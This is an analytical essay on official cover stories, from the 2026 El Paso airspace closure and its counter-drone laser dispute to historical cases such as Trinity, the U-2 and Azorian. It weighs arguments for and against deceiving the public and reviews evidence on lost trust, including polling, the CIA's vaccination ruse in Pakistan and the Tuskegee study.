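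A spokesman for Fort Bliss, the Army base beside the airport, weakened this account by telling reporters that the base was as surprised by the closure as anyone, according to TWZ's *Claims Swirl Around Government’s Response To Cartel Drone Threat* (2026). By early afternoon in Washington, CBS News and CNN were reporting that the real cause was a dispute about a laser.

### The laser and the balloon

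The weapon was a LOCUST, a laser made by AeroVironment that holds a beam on a drone until the heat damages it. Light that misses the drone keeps travelling, so the FAA wanted to know what it might do to an airliner. Officials and airline sources told Reuters reporter Shepardson that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss this on 20 February, but that the Army and the Department of Homeland Security went ahead without the FAA's approval, and that the FAA then stopped the flights.

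Border agents had already fired the laser, which was on loan from the Pentagon. A US official told NPR (2026) that the agents had shot down what they thought was a cartel drone, but that it now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also describes the object as mylar balloons. But OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the first firing "did not hit a target". That might mean only that it hit no drone, but no agency seems to have published a record of the shot that would settle the question.

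Another explanation circulated on the first day. An industry official whom the FAA had briefed told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Pentagon had been flying its own drones against the cartels from a base near the airport without telling the FAA where they would be. The flights could have added to the FAA's worries, since the drones, like the laser, were military systems operating near a busy airport. But later letters and briefings in Congress dealt mainly with the laser.

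### Deception or confusion between agencies

Some of the evidence suggests honest confusion. During the night, airport staff received an intelligence note from the Department of Homeland Security about efforts to counter possible drones from Mexico. According to the note, the FAA was protecting civil aircraft in case the military decided to intercept the drones, so Duffy's staff did not invent the drone explanation the next morning. The border agents apparently believed they were firing at a drone. One official also told CBS News that the military had disabled at least one real cartel drone, although it is unclear when.

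But a drone incursion does not explain a ten-day closure. Shepardson noted that a drone sighting near an airport usually causes only a brief pause in traffic. A Homeland Security official told Congress in 2025 that the government detected more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. None of them led the FAA to shut a major airport for days.

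Duffy's claim that the agencies had acted together is harder to defend. On the day of the closure, an administration official insisted that the agencies were in lockstep, The Texas Tribune reported. But the administration later told El Paso Matters, a local news organisation, that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had closed the airspace "without alerting White House, Pentagon, or Homeland Security officials". The two statements cannot both be right, and the second fits the reports of a dispute.

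At a press conference about the trucking industry on 20 February, Duffy said that closing the airspace had not been a mistake and that he did not think there had been a lack of communication. When a reporter asked about his post, he answered, "I use information that I get" (Skores and Cooper, 2026, *Transportation secretary says it was not a mistake to close airspace around El Paso*). He then asked for questions about trucking and said he would answer Congress first.

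Officials most likely took a real suspicion about drones, left out the laser and the quarrel, and published the result in a hurry. Duffy's post does not look like a cover story, because nobody seems to have prepared it and the Fort Bliss spokesman had not heard it. No public document shows what Duffy knew when he wrote it, so there is not enough evidence to call it disinformation. Even so, the post misled people about why they had missed their flights, and officials had plenty of time afterwards to correct it.

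### Who contradicted the account

The cartel explanation didn't last because too many people outside the Pentagon already knew about the dispute. The FAA was a party to it and had little reason to accept an account in which it had merely helped the military deal with a drone. According to TWZ, CBS News found that the airlines also knew about the impasse. They had to decide whether to fly, so vague security reasons were of little use to them.

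Local politicians had not been told the secret, yet they had to answer to angry residents. Escobar said the same day that the federal account "does not add up", and El Paso's mayor complained that nobody had warned the city. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones at the border. None of them could prove what had happened, but reporters did not have to rely on one anonymous source or wait years for a file to be released.

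The FAA's airspace closure also exposed the laser use that the cartel explanation had left out. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wrote that the closure had made Congress and the public aware of the first known use of an anti-drone laser in the United States outside controlled conditions. Without the closure, the use of the laser against a balloon in the desert might have stayed secret for much longer.

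### Hearings and inquiries since February

A week after the closure, three leading House Democrats complained that their committees had received "little or no substantive information", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Democrats Seek Classified Briefing on El Paso Air Closure* (2026).

On 26 February Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for the Pentagon's top homeland defence post, told senators, "This was not a failure." According to Kheel's *Senators question pentagon official over el paso airspace closure*, Ditlevson argued that the law required the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA, which it had done for 14 months, but not to get its approval. Senator Tim Kaine replied that the Pentagon had reportedly given notice only minutes before firing. The same day, the public learned that soldiers had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The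 agency had not told the military it was flying there.

After a closed briefing on 4 March, senators from both parties criticized the agencies. Republican Ted Cruz said that coordination "fell far below what should have happened", according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026). Cantwell wrote that the agencies' leaders had acknowledged serious failures, and that using the laser without adequate coordination had "likely violated the law". The officials' private account was much closer to the anonymous reports of 11 February than to Duffy's post.

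Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of three departments to investigate jointly. In her letter (Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office, 2026), she disputes Ditlevson's reading of the law, which also requires a joint assessment of the risk to air traffic. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for that assessment. Duckworth added that the administration had called the incidents classified, and she asked the inspectors to check whether officials had classified too much.

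No inspector general appears to have published findings on El Paso. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining anti-drone systems, but DoD Office of Inspector General's *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) limits the evaluation to gaps in how well they work together. In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a requirement in the annual defence bill for the Pentagon to explain the closure. Lopez (2026), in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, quotes its sponsor as expecting "a full report coming on exactly what happened". In August, after an air crash in southern New Mexico, he was still asking for a joint briefing on how the FAA and the Pentagon coordinate.

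The safety dispute moved faster. In March the agencies tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, firing it at part of a retired Boeing 767 and checking that it shut off when aircraft came near. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The FAA may therefore have been too cautious in February, although it did not have these results then. The military task force that ran the tests declined to give DefenseScoop the safety agreement, so outsiders cannot see its conditions.

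By September, military officials were publicizing the weapon, telling CBS News that a laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks. Seven months earlier, neither Duffy nor the Pentagon had mentioned a laser when explaining why El Paso's airport had closed.

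## What the cases share, and whether the lies were needed

The military was publicising its anti-drone laser within seven months of the El Paso closure, so the story about a cartel drone cannot have protected much. Some of the earlier deceptions had better reasons. Whether officials needed a false account depends mainly on whether the adversary already knew the secret, and whether saying less would have kept it.

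### The cases compared

This table omits the Roswell debris and the Montana missiles because nobody has shown that officials knowingly gave a false account of either. The entries for the saucer photographs, Bennewitz and Yankee Blue rest largely on what people said years later.

| Case | What officials hid | False or misleading account | Whom it misled | Did the adversary know? | How long it lasted | Who exposed it | Who was harmed |
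|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | The atomic bomb | An ammunition magazine had exploded | New Mexico residents and newspapers | Japan did not; the Soviet Union had spies in the project | Three weeks | The US government, after Hiroshima | Families downwind, whom nobody warned |
| Nevada tests, 1951–62 | The danger of fallout | The tests had hurt nobody outside the site | People downwind | The tests were public | More than 20 years, though some residents had doubts early on | Sheep owners, Congress and the lawsuits | People who could have avoided some of the fallout |
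| Camera balloons, 1956 | Photography of the Soviet Union | Weather research | The Western public | Yes, once it had the cameras | Weeks | The Soviet government | Nobody directly, as far as is known |
| U-2, 1956–60 | Spy flights | Weather research | Citizens of the US and host countries, and most of Congress | Yes, from July 1956 | Four years | Khrushchev | NASA's reputation and perhaps the Paris summit |
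| Azorian, 1972–75 | The raising of a Soviet submarine | Deep-sea mining | Reporters, mining firms and diplomats | Apparently not | Just over two years | The press, after a burglary | Firms and diplomats who relied on the story |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | An anthrax leak from a military laboratory | Contaminated meat | Residents and foreign scientists | The US suspected it by 1980 | 13 years | Soviet journalists, Yeltsin, local pathologists and Meselson's team | Victims whom early treatment might have saved |
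| Saucer photographs, 1980s | The F-117 | Captured alien craft | People near Area 51 | It knew of stealth research, but probably not the shape | More than 30 years | The colonel, after he retired | Nobody identified |
| Bennewitz, 1980s | Probably secret work at Kirtland | Alien activity | Bennewitz and other UFO researchers | Unknown | Until about 1989 | William Moore | Bennewitz |
| Yankee Blue, until 2023 | Unclear, perhaps nothing | A programme to copy alien craft | Air Force officers | Unknown | Decades | AARO and The Wall Street Journal | The officers it frightened |
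| Phone records, 2013 | Bulk collection of call records | The NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions | The public | The press had reported much of it in 2006 | 12 weeks | Snowden | People whose records the NSA held |
| El Paso, 2026 | A laser and a dispute between agencies | A cartel drone incursion | Travellers and residents | Unknown | Hours | Officials and reporters | Travellers misled about their cancelled flights |

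The Soviet government learned the truth about the camera balloons and the U-2 before the American public did. In Nevada, the AEC announced its tests and the danger was to people living nearby, so there was hardly an adversary to deceive. Only the Trinity cover story ended because the government had planned to reveal the secret, and even that announcement disclosed the bomb but not the fallout in New Mexico.

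How long an account lasted depended largely on who could contradict it. The officers who heard about Yankee Blue could not discuss it with anyone, and in Sverdlovsk the KGB had taken the hospital records. A rival agency, the airlines and a member of Congress all knew about the dispute at El Paso.

The table cannot show how often cover stories succeed, because a story that still works would not be in it. The legal scholar David Pozen notes the same difficulty in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), pointing out that researchers can examine government secrets only after they have come out, and can never know how those compare with the ones still hidden.

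### How the cases differ

Hiding a weapon usually leaves citizens no less able to look after themselves, but hiding a danger takes that ability away. At Trinity, officials used one story to hide both, though they didn't need to. Laurence's text mentioned gas shells so that the army could evacuate people if necessary. Officers could have used the same excuse to tell the Ratliffs to leave their ranch without mentioning a bomb.

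In Sverdlovsk, the army's silence probably did more harm than the false story that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak. Along with that story, officials provided antibiotics and vaccination. Doctors lost the first week because the army had told them nothing, and even an anthrax warning with an invented cause would have helped them.

Preparation makes a story more convincing, but it can commit officials to a story that no longer fits the facts. The CIA wrote its U-2 statements on the assumption that the pilot was dead, and kept using them when he might have survived. Improvised accounts are hard to keep consistent, as Clapper's three explanations and the administration's conflicting statements about El Paso showed. Preparation also leaves evidence. Laurence's drafts prove that the army knew its statement was false, whereas nobody can prove what Duffy knew.

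It also matters who authorised the deception. Senior officials approved the U-2 and Azorian stories, so they could weigh the harm and decide when to stop. Investigators still do not know whether anyone above the local commanders approved the saucer photographs or Yankee Blue. If nobody did, nobody was responsible for ending them, which may be why the Yankee Blue briefings continued for more than thirty years after the Cold War ended.

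Lies to courts and legislators do a different kind of damage, because these bodies are supposed to check officials on the public's behalf. Judge Carney could not have ruled properly on the FBI's records while he believed there were only a few. Clapper's answer is a less clear example, because Wyden and other members of the committee already knew about the phone records. It mainly misled people watching the hearing, although it also put a false statement into the Senate's record.

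### The case for deceiving the public

The strongest practical argument for lying is that silence can give a secret away. The Navy could refuse to discuss nuclear weapons because it gave the same answer about every ship. But an army that normally explains its accidents invites questions when it refuses to explain one. Pozen adds that when outsiders know nothing about a programme, even a small disclosure can reveal a good deal, because intelligence analysts piece together fragments that look harmless on their own. A partial admission may therefore reveal more than officials intend.

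Surprise can also save lives. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade Germany that the main attack would come near Calais. If they had told their own newspapers the truth, the German army would have read it too. The political scientist Joseph Nye wrote in Project Syndicate in 2016 that deception may be necessary for success in wartime or in a counter-terrorism operation.

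John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, argues more broadly in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) that there are "good strategic reasons for leaders to lie to their publics". For example, Franklin Roosevelt lied about a naval incident in 1941 to help bring the United States into the Second World War, and Lyndon Johnson lied about events in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 to win support for war in Vietnam. Mearsheimer says these presidents were acting in what they believed was the national interest, though he does not claim they were always wise.

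He also found that leaders lie to their own people more than to foreign governments, according to the Cato Institute's *Why US Leaders Deceive Their Own People*. Rival governments distrust each other, so lies between them seldom work, but citizens are more inclined to believe their leaders. The U-2 case fits this pattern, since most Americans had no reason to question the weather story.

According to a summary of his book on the bookseller's site SlugBooks, Mearsheimer accepts that such lies can backfire and gives the U-2 as one example. *Leviathan's Lies*, a review in The American Conservative, judges him still too generous, because the book's own evidence makes harm "more than a possibility". *When Presidents Lie*, in The Nation, disputes the motive, arguing that with few exceptions presidents lie for political convenience and not to keep information from an enemy.

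The record partly supports that objection. The AEC classified papers on human experiments to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and the CIA hid its part in the Robertson panel long after anyone could have gained from knowing it. But Azorian's planners were plainly trying to deceive Moscow, so convenience does not explain every case.

The United States Studies Centre's *What Lies Beneath* reports that Mearsheimer thinks leaders in democracies are more likely than autocrats to exaggerate foreign threats, because they depend more on public opinion. The table above doesn't show whether democracies deceive more in general, since nearly all its cases are American, and the one fully Soviet case lasted longer than most of the others.

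### Whether saying less would have worked

A false account was necessary only if the adversary did not already know the secret, silence would have given it away, and no partial admission would have protected it. Azorian and the first three weeks of the Trinity story come closest to meeting all three conditions.

The CIA could hardly have sent a 600-foot ship to the place where a Soviet submarine had sunk without giving a reason. If the ship had sailed openly as a government research vessel, the Soviet navy would probably have watched it much more closely. The mining story let the crew work for several weeks with Soviet ships nearby. Once the press had the truth, however, Ford's silence was enough to avoid a confrontation. The lie was needed for the voyage, but whether recovering a 38-foot piece of the submarine justified it remains an open question.

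People across a wide area saw the Trinity flash, and reporters would have looked for an explanation if the army had offered none. Announcing the test of a powerful new explosive would have come close to revealing the truth while Japan was still fighting. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, but the army still had reason to keep it from Japan, the bomb's imminent target. These reasons no longer applied after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, and secrecy never required the army to leave families in the fallout.

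The case for the U-2 cover story weakened over time. The weather story gave Turkey, Pakistan and other host countries something to tell their citizens, and refusing to comment on a strange new aircraft would have been awkward for them. But the story did not keep the flights secret from Moscow, and by May 1960 the United States would have done better to announce only that an aircraft was missing.

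The Air Force's conduct suggests that the saucer photographs were unnecessary. After Harold Brown's 1980 announcement, the Air Force said nothing more about the F-117, even when one crashed. This partial admission followed by silence protected technology that was worth hiding, and it worked for eight years.

The Nevada assurances fail the test most clearly. Soviet scientists would have learned nothing about the bomb from an earlier warning to the people of St. George to stay indoors. Detailed fallout measurements might have helped them estimate how it worked, but they could try to collect their own samples from the air, as American aircraft did after the Soviet test of 1949. Officials could advise people about milk and washing without publishing any measurements.

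Instead of blaming meat, Soviet officials could also have said that anthrax had escaped from a vaccine laboratory, since the 1972 convention allowed defensive research. This would still have misled people about the weapons programme, but doctors could have begun treatment within a day or two. Foreign governments would certainly have asked to see Compound 19, but the convention provided for no inspectors, and Soviet officials were used to refusing such requests.

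Clapper could have offered to answer in a closed session. Because Wyden had asked a yes-or-no question, a refusal to answer in public might have sounded like a yes, but it would have revealed only a general practice that *USA Today* had described in 2006. In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with another, set out in a public statute that named no targets. At El Paso, officials could have given only the "special security reasons" cited in the original notice. Nobody has identified any technology that Yankee Blue protected.

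### Could officials have defended the lie in public?

Even a lie that works may be wrong. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a way to judge this. She argued that people who are tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative. If they find none, they should weigh the moral arguments on both sides and ask how a public of reasonable people would respond. That public must include the people who would be deceived, because liars usually overestimate the good their lies will do and miss some of the harm. Bok held that a democratic government should use only deceptive practices that citizens can debate and accept in advance.

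If an official had asked New Mexico ranchers in 1944 whether the army could lie about a weapons test to keep it secret from Japan, many would probably have agreed, provided the army got them out of danger. It is hard to imagine them agreeing to let doctors sample their drinking water for weeks without telling them why.

Bok would also count small lies that officials barely notice. According to a review of her book in The New York Review of Books, she complains that people class many fairly serious lies with harmless politeness. The CIA's letters to Leon Davidson are a good example. Each false reply about the tape from space was minor and probably meant to close a tiresome file. In a later lecture, MassINC's *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, Bok described deceit as a burden on the whole community as well as on individuals. Davidson's case gives this modest support, since he passed his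 suspicions on to others.

A public debate about a particular cover story would ruin it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that citizens would support cannot work if everyone knows about them, yet citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they do not know about. Thompson's answer is to keep the decision about secrecy public even when the policy itself is secret. Citizens know that the police use unmarked cars, for instance, and can debate the practice without learning which cars they are. Immanuel Kant's older test of publicity similarly allows an action to stay hidden, because the test applies to the general rule behind the action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

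Citizens could apply this to cover stories by deciding openly that the Pentagon may give a false account of a secret aircraft, but never of a health hazard and never to a court or Congress. Foreign intelligence services would learn little from such a rule, because they already assume that their rivals lie. People at home would have another reason to doubt every official statement about aircraft, but they would at least know which other statements they could still rely on. The United States has not had such a debate, and the public learned from a draft manual in 1992 that contractors were permitted to use cover stories.

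The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska doubts that necessity can ever give a democratic government authority to keep such secrets. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she responds to Gabriel Schoenfeld's argument that the survival of American democracy justified the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. His argument implies that officials may override the public's right to know when danger passes a certain threshold. Mokrosinska argues that each new kind of threat gives officials a reason to move the threshold, until it no longer restrains them, and that citizens often disagree about how serious the danger is. In *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), she uses the NSA's surveillance as an example, because secrecy stopped people from debating how much privacy they would give up for security.

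She allows for some hard cases. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher David Owen, she suggests that a community may come to "vindicate" a secret, meaning that it has no reason to regret what officials did even though no principle authorised it beforehand. Many Americans would probably say this of hiding the bomb from Japan. But people can vindicate a secret only once they learn about it. The Ratliffs' neighbours could not judge the army's treatment of the family in 1945, because they did not know that the ranch was contaminated.

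### Officials who believe their own accounts

The arguments so far assume that officials know the truth and choose to hide it. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt questioned this in "Lying in Politics", a November 1971 essay in The New York Review of Books. The essay examined the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American decisions in Vietnam that the press had obtained that year. Arendt wrote that the lies it recorded were hardly ever meant for the enemy, and that in the Gulf of Tonkin affair North Vietnam knew all the facts while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee knew none.

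Arendt retells a medieval story about a sentry who sounds a false alarm as a joke, then runs to the walls himself when the townspeople believe him. Liars who convince enough people may come to believe their own lies. She thought the order was reversed in Vietnam: "The deceivers started with self-deception." Senior officials were so sure they could manage public opinion that they ignored accurate reports from their own intelligence services. She also blamed excessive secrecy, because there were so many classified documents that officials cleared to read everything had no time to search them for important facts.

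Arendt's argument about a failing war may apply less well to secret technology, because the designers of a cover story have to know exactly what they are hiding, as the planners of Azorian clearly did. Arendt would have agreed in part, since she thought a lie works only while the liar keeps a clear idea of the truth. But few people inside a government know the truth, and the others may act on the false version. Gorbachev, for example, received a misleading memorandum about his own country's weapons, and Eisenhower approved U-2 flights after the CIA told him that no pilot would survive a crash.

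Yankee Blue is the closest match to her sentry. Air Force officers made up a secret, other officers believed it, and decades later the government had to pay investigators to check its own people's claims.

### Secrets that nobody can ask about

Pozen is concerned more with whether outsiders know enough to ask a question than with lying. He argues that secrets vary in depth according to how many people know about them, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The kinds of people can matter more than the number. Hundreds of officers heard about Yankee Blue, but they all worked under similar rules. Far fewer people may have known about the El Paso laser dispute at first, but they worked for agencies with conflicting interests.

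Pozen accepts that a few operations would fail if anyone outside suspected them, but he thinks officials should be very sceptical of claims that an operation needs such deep secrecy. People who keep a deep secret lose the advice of outsiders and are the only ones who decide what counts as a good result. Deep secrets can also be more prone to dramatic leaks, since an unhappy insider has few people to complain to. His example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called *The New York Times* about the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance.

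He considers a deep secret less objectionable when officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, would do severe damage by disclosing the secret, and admit what they did as soon and as fully as they can. The secrecy about the bomb itself in July 1945 meets most of these conditions. The phone records programme falls short on nearly all of them. It began on the president's authority alone, continued for years after the emergency of 2001, affected almost everyone with a telephone, and became public through a leak.

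Pozen would make secrets shallower by having governments publish the general kinds of secret activity and their legal reasons for them, while keeping particular targets and methods hidden. Where even that is too risky, he would have them tell Congress or another agency. He prefers this to freedom of information requests, which are useless to someone who does not know what to request. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) agreed about the requests. Despite his remedies, it called his conclusion that a vast space lies between total exposure and total secrecy "very troubling" for freedom of information advocates.

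Jenny-Brooke Condon, another legal scholar, argues that governments can also hide illegal conduct behind a secret that everyone knows exists. The phone records case supports her point. From 2011, people knew from Wyden's public hints that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but they could not challenge it without knowing what it was. Pozen's proposal to publish legal interpretations would have helped, because officials could have disclosed the disputed claim, that everyone's records were "relevant", without identifying any suspects.

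## How much trust was lost: surveys, natural experiments and the value of a denial

To judge whether a lie was worth telling, we need to know how much public trust it destroyed, which is much harder to measure than the value of the secret it protected. Americans trust their government far less than they did in the 1950s, but wars, scandals and the economy probably explain most of the decline. The best evidence that a single exposed deception can change how people behave comes from two medical cases, in Pakistan and Alabama, neither of which involved secret technology.

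### Trust in the US government since 1958

Since 1958 American pollsters have asked people how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Bell (2025) compiles the results for the Pew Research Center in *Public Trust in Government*. In 1958, 73 per cent answered "just about always" or "most of the time". In September 2025, 17 per cent did, one of the lowest figures on record.

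If exposed cover stories had caused much of this decline, trust should have dropped when they came out. Bell's figures show no such drops.

| What became public | Last poll before | First poll after |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about the U-2, May 1960 | 73% (1958) | 77% (1964) |
| Project Azorian, early 1975 | 36% (December 1974) | 36% (February 1976) |
| The phone records order, June 2013 | 20% (May 2013) | 19% (October 2013) |
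| The Yankee Blue briefings, June 2025 | 17% (February 2025) | 17% (September 2025) |

This is a weak test. The series has no polls between 1958 and 1964, so trust could have fallen after the U-2 affair and then recovered. A poll of about a thousand people has a margin of error of three or four percentage points, enough to hide a real loss. The question is also about whether the government does what is right, and someone might think that it usually does even though it lies about spy planes.

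Larger events moved the figures much more. Trust fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 53 per cent in 1972, during the Vietnam War, and to 36 per cent by the end of 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Officials lied about both, so deception probably did a good deal of damage, but the lies concerned a war and a political burglary, not secret technology. After the attacks of September 2001, trust rose to 60 per cent in one October poll. The NSA secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk that same month, so high trust doesn't show that officials are being open.

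People also trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, trust fell from 35 to 9 per cent among Democrats and rose from 11 to 26 per cent among Republicans. Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low* (2025) describes the same pattern. Swings of that size would make the effect of one exposed cover story almost impossible to detect.

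### Polls around the 2013 leak

Of the cases here, the phone records leak has the best-timed polls. CBS News and *The New York Times* found trust at 20 per cent just before the leak and 17 per cent in November 2013. Pew found 26 per cent in January 2013, 19 per cent in October and 24 per cent in February 2014. The October poll took place during a government shutdown, which probably lowered trust by itself. The leak may have reduced general trust in the government, but either the loss was small or trust had mostly recovered within nine months.

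Opinion of the surveillance itself changed more. In Pew's polls, approval of the NSA's data collection fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014, while disapproval rose from 44 to 53 per cent. People apparently changed their view of one programme but not of the whole government. But newspapers published many more of Snowden's documents in those months, so the polls cannot separate the effect of Clapper's false answer to the Senate from the effect of the surveillance he had denied.

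There is also some evidence that people changed their behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that people viewed terrorism-related Wikipedia articles noticeably less after June 2013. This looks more like fear of surveillance than disbelief in official statements, although the same person could easily have felt both.

### Polls on UFO secrecy

Polls about UFOs measure more directly whether people think the government is hiding something. Gallup's *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of Americans thought in July 2026 that the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling them. CBS News (2026) found 84 per cent a month earlier, and the polling firm YouGov found 65 per cent in 2021.

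| Date | Pollster | Government is holding back | Government is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Gallup | 71% | 19% |
| June 2019 | Gallup | 68% | 29% |
| 2021 | YouGov | 65% | 11% |
| 2024, after AARO's historical report | YouGov | More than 60% | 11% |
| June 2026, after the first file releases | CBS News | 84% | 16% |
| July 2026 | Gallup | 78% | 17% |

Much of the variation comes from how pollsters treat people who are unsure. CBS News reported only two answers, which pushed both figures up, while about a quarter of YouGov's respondents chose neither. The Hill's *Nearly half of Americans think government is hiding evidence of UFOs* describes another poll, in which only 44 per cent believed that the government was hiding information and 28 per cent disagreed.

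In Gallup's polls, suspicion rose by seven points between 1996 and 2026, but the share with no opinion fell from 10 to 5 per cent. Among people with an opinion, suspicion was 79 per cent in 1996, 70 per cent in 2019 and 82 per cent in 2026. The three-point difference between 1996 and 2026 is small enough to be chance. The rise since 2019 is probably real, but other events in those years could also have raised suspicion, including David Grusch's claims to Congress about recovered alien craft, so it would be rash to attribute the rise to the 2026 releases.

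Suspecting secrecy is also different from believing in aliens. In the July 2026 poll, only 37 per cent thought any UFOs had been alien spacecraft. In 2019, 56 per cent told Gallup that people who report UFOs are seeing something real, up from 47 per cent in 1996. Gallup suggested that greater awareness of military testing might be one reason.

The suspicious majority is partly right, because AARO did leave the forged evidence out of its 2024 report. A high level of suspicion therefore doesn't prove that the public has become unreasonable. Answers were almost the same across parties, with 78 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats telling Gallup that the government was withholding information about UFOs. The parties were 17 points apart on general trust in 2025, so answers to the UFO question probably reflect a view of government secrecy that doesn't change much with the president.

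### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

To find out how an exposed deception affects trust, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can estimate this by comparing groups that had different reasons to react to the same news.

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the city. His staff did not know the drive's real purpose. The agency hoped they would collect DNA from children in the compound to compare with DNA from bin Laden's dead sister. It is still unclear whether they obtained any. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* exposed the ruse on 11 July.

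The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they had a real plot to point to, and in a religious ruling in June 2012 they cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimates the effect on vaccination.

The economists used a national household survey with records for 18,795 young children in 115 districts, and counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination recorded on a card. Parents usually decide about the polio vaccine in a baby's first three months, so children born after July 2011 were fully exposed to the news and those born before that March mostly were not. To identify districts where the news would have had more or less effect, they used the 2008 vote for an alliance of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The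 alliance won about 3 per cent nationally but more than 20 per cent in some districts.

This method is called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form it calculates

effect = (change where support was high) − (change where support was low).

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a good harvest or a vaccine shortage. It relies on the assumption that the two kinds of district would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had fairly closely before the disclosure.

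For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support (roughly how far a typical district is from the average), the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. The shares with a first measles dose and a first dose against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. In relative terms, these are declines of 12 to 20 per cent. Comparing a district near the top of the range of Islamist support with one near the bottom gives a decline of 23 to 39 per cent.

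The damage extended to other kinds of health care. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to see a formal doctor, and mothers relied more on traditional birth attendants. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of support, which nearly doubled the average. The polio result is less certain because the economists had only yearly figures, so they had to count all of 2011 as coming after the disclosure.

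Most of the decline seems to have come from parents refusing vaccines rather than from fewer vaccinators reaching these districts. Attacks on health workers began in July 2012, when the last children in the sample were being born, and official records showed no unusual drop in vaccination drives. The survey also excluded the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where much of the violence took place.

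It is harder to say what changed parents' minds, because they heard about the CIA's ruse and the Taliban's propaganda together. Vaccination fell more where people did not follow or trust the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse well. It also fell about three points further for girls, whom the sterilisation rumour particularly concerned. In districts with the least Islamist support, it hardly fell. The main estimate would miss a drop that was equal everywhere, but the simple before-and-after figures for these districts show little sign of one. The truth about the ruse therefore seems to have done its harm by making a false story more believable to people already inclined to accept it, and probably did not put most parents off on its own.

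### The Tuskegee study

The US Public Health Service, which also endorsed the AEC's account of the Utah sheep, studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors told the men they were receiving treatment, but withheld effective drugs to see how the disease developed. The press exposed the study in July 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether news of the Tuskegee syphilis study kept other Black men away from doctors. They simultaneously compared older Black men with other groups, the years before 1972 with the years after, and people living near Tuskegee with people living farther away. Each comparison helps rule out other explanations. If a hospital near Tuskegee had closed in 1973, for example, white men and Black women there would also have seen doctors less often.

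"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" found that mistrust of doctors and deaths both rose among older Black men after the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, while visits to doctors and hospital care fell. The paper estimates that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would be about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

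That is a very large effect for one news story, and other researchers have doubted it. When the study appeared, The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* warned that linking the scandal to deaths without a clear causal connection could add to mistrust. The economist Robert Kaestner (2024) later re-examined the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*. He accepted that it was plausible the scandal had created mistrust, but concluded that the study "does not provide credible evidence" that the scandal raised Black men's death rate.

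Some men could well have avoided doctors after reading about Tuskegee even if the estimated effect on life expectancy is wrong. For this avoidance to have cut life expectancy by a year and a half by 1980, the care they missed would have had to be unusually important, and missing it would have had to kill quickly. The distance comparison is also indirect, because the story was national news and a Black man in Chicago could have read it as easily as one in Alabama.

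Later research found more reluctance to get Covid-19 vaccines in places nearer Tuskegee. According to the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, the researchers repeated their analysis for Tulsa, Oklahoma, where a white mob attacked a Black neighbourhood in 1921, and found no such pattern. They attributed the difference to the government's part in the Tuskegee study. This is a sensible check, but Tulsa and Tuskegee differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

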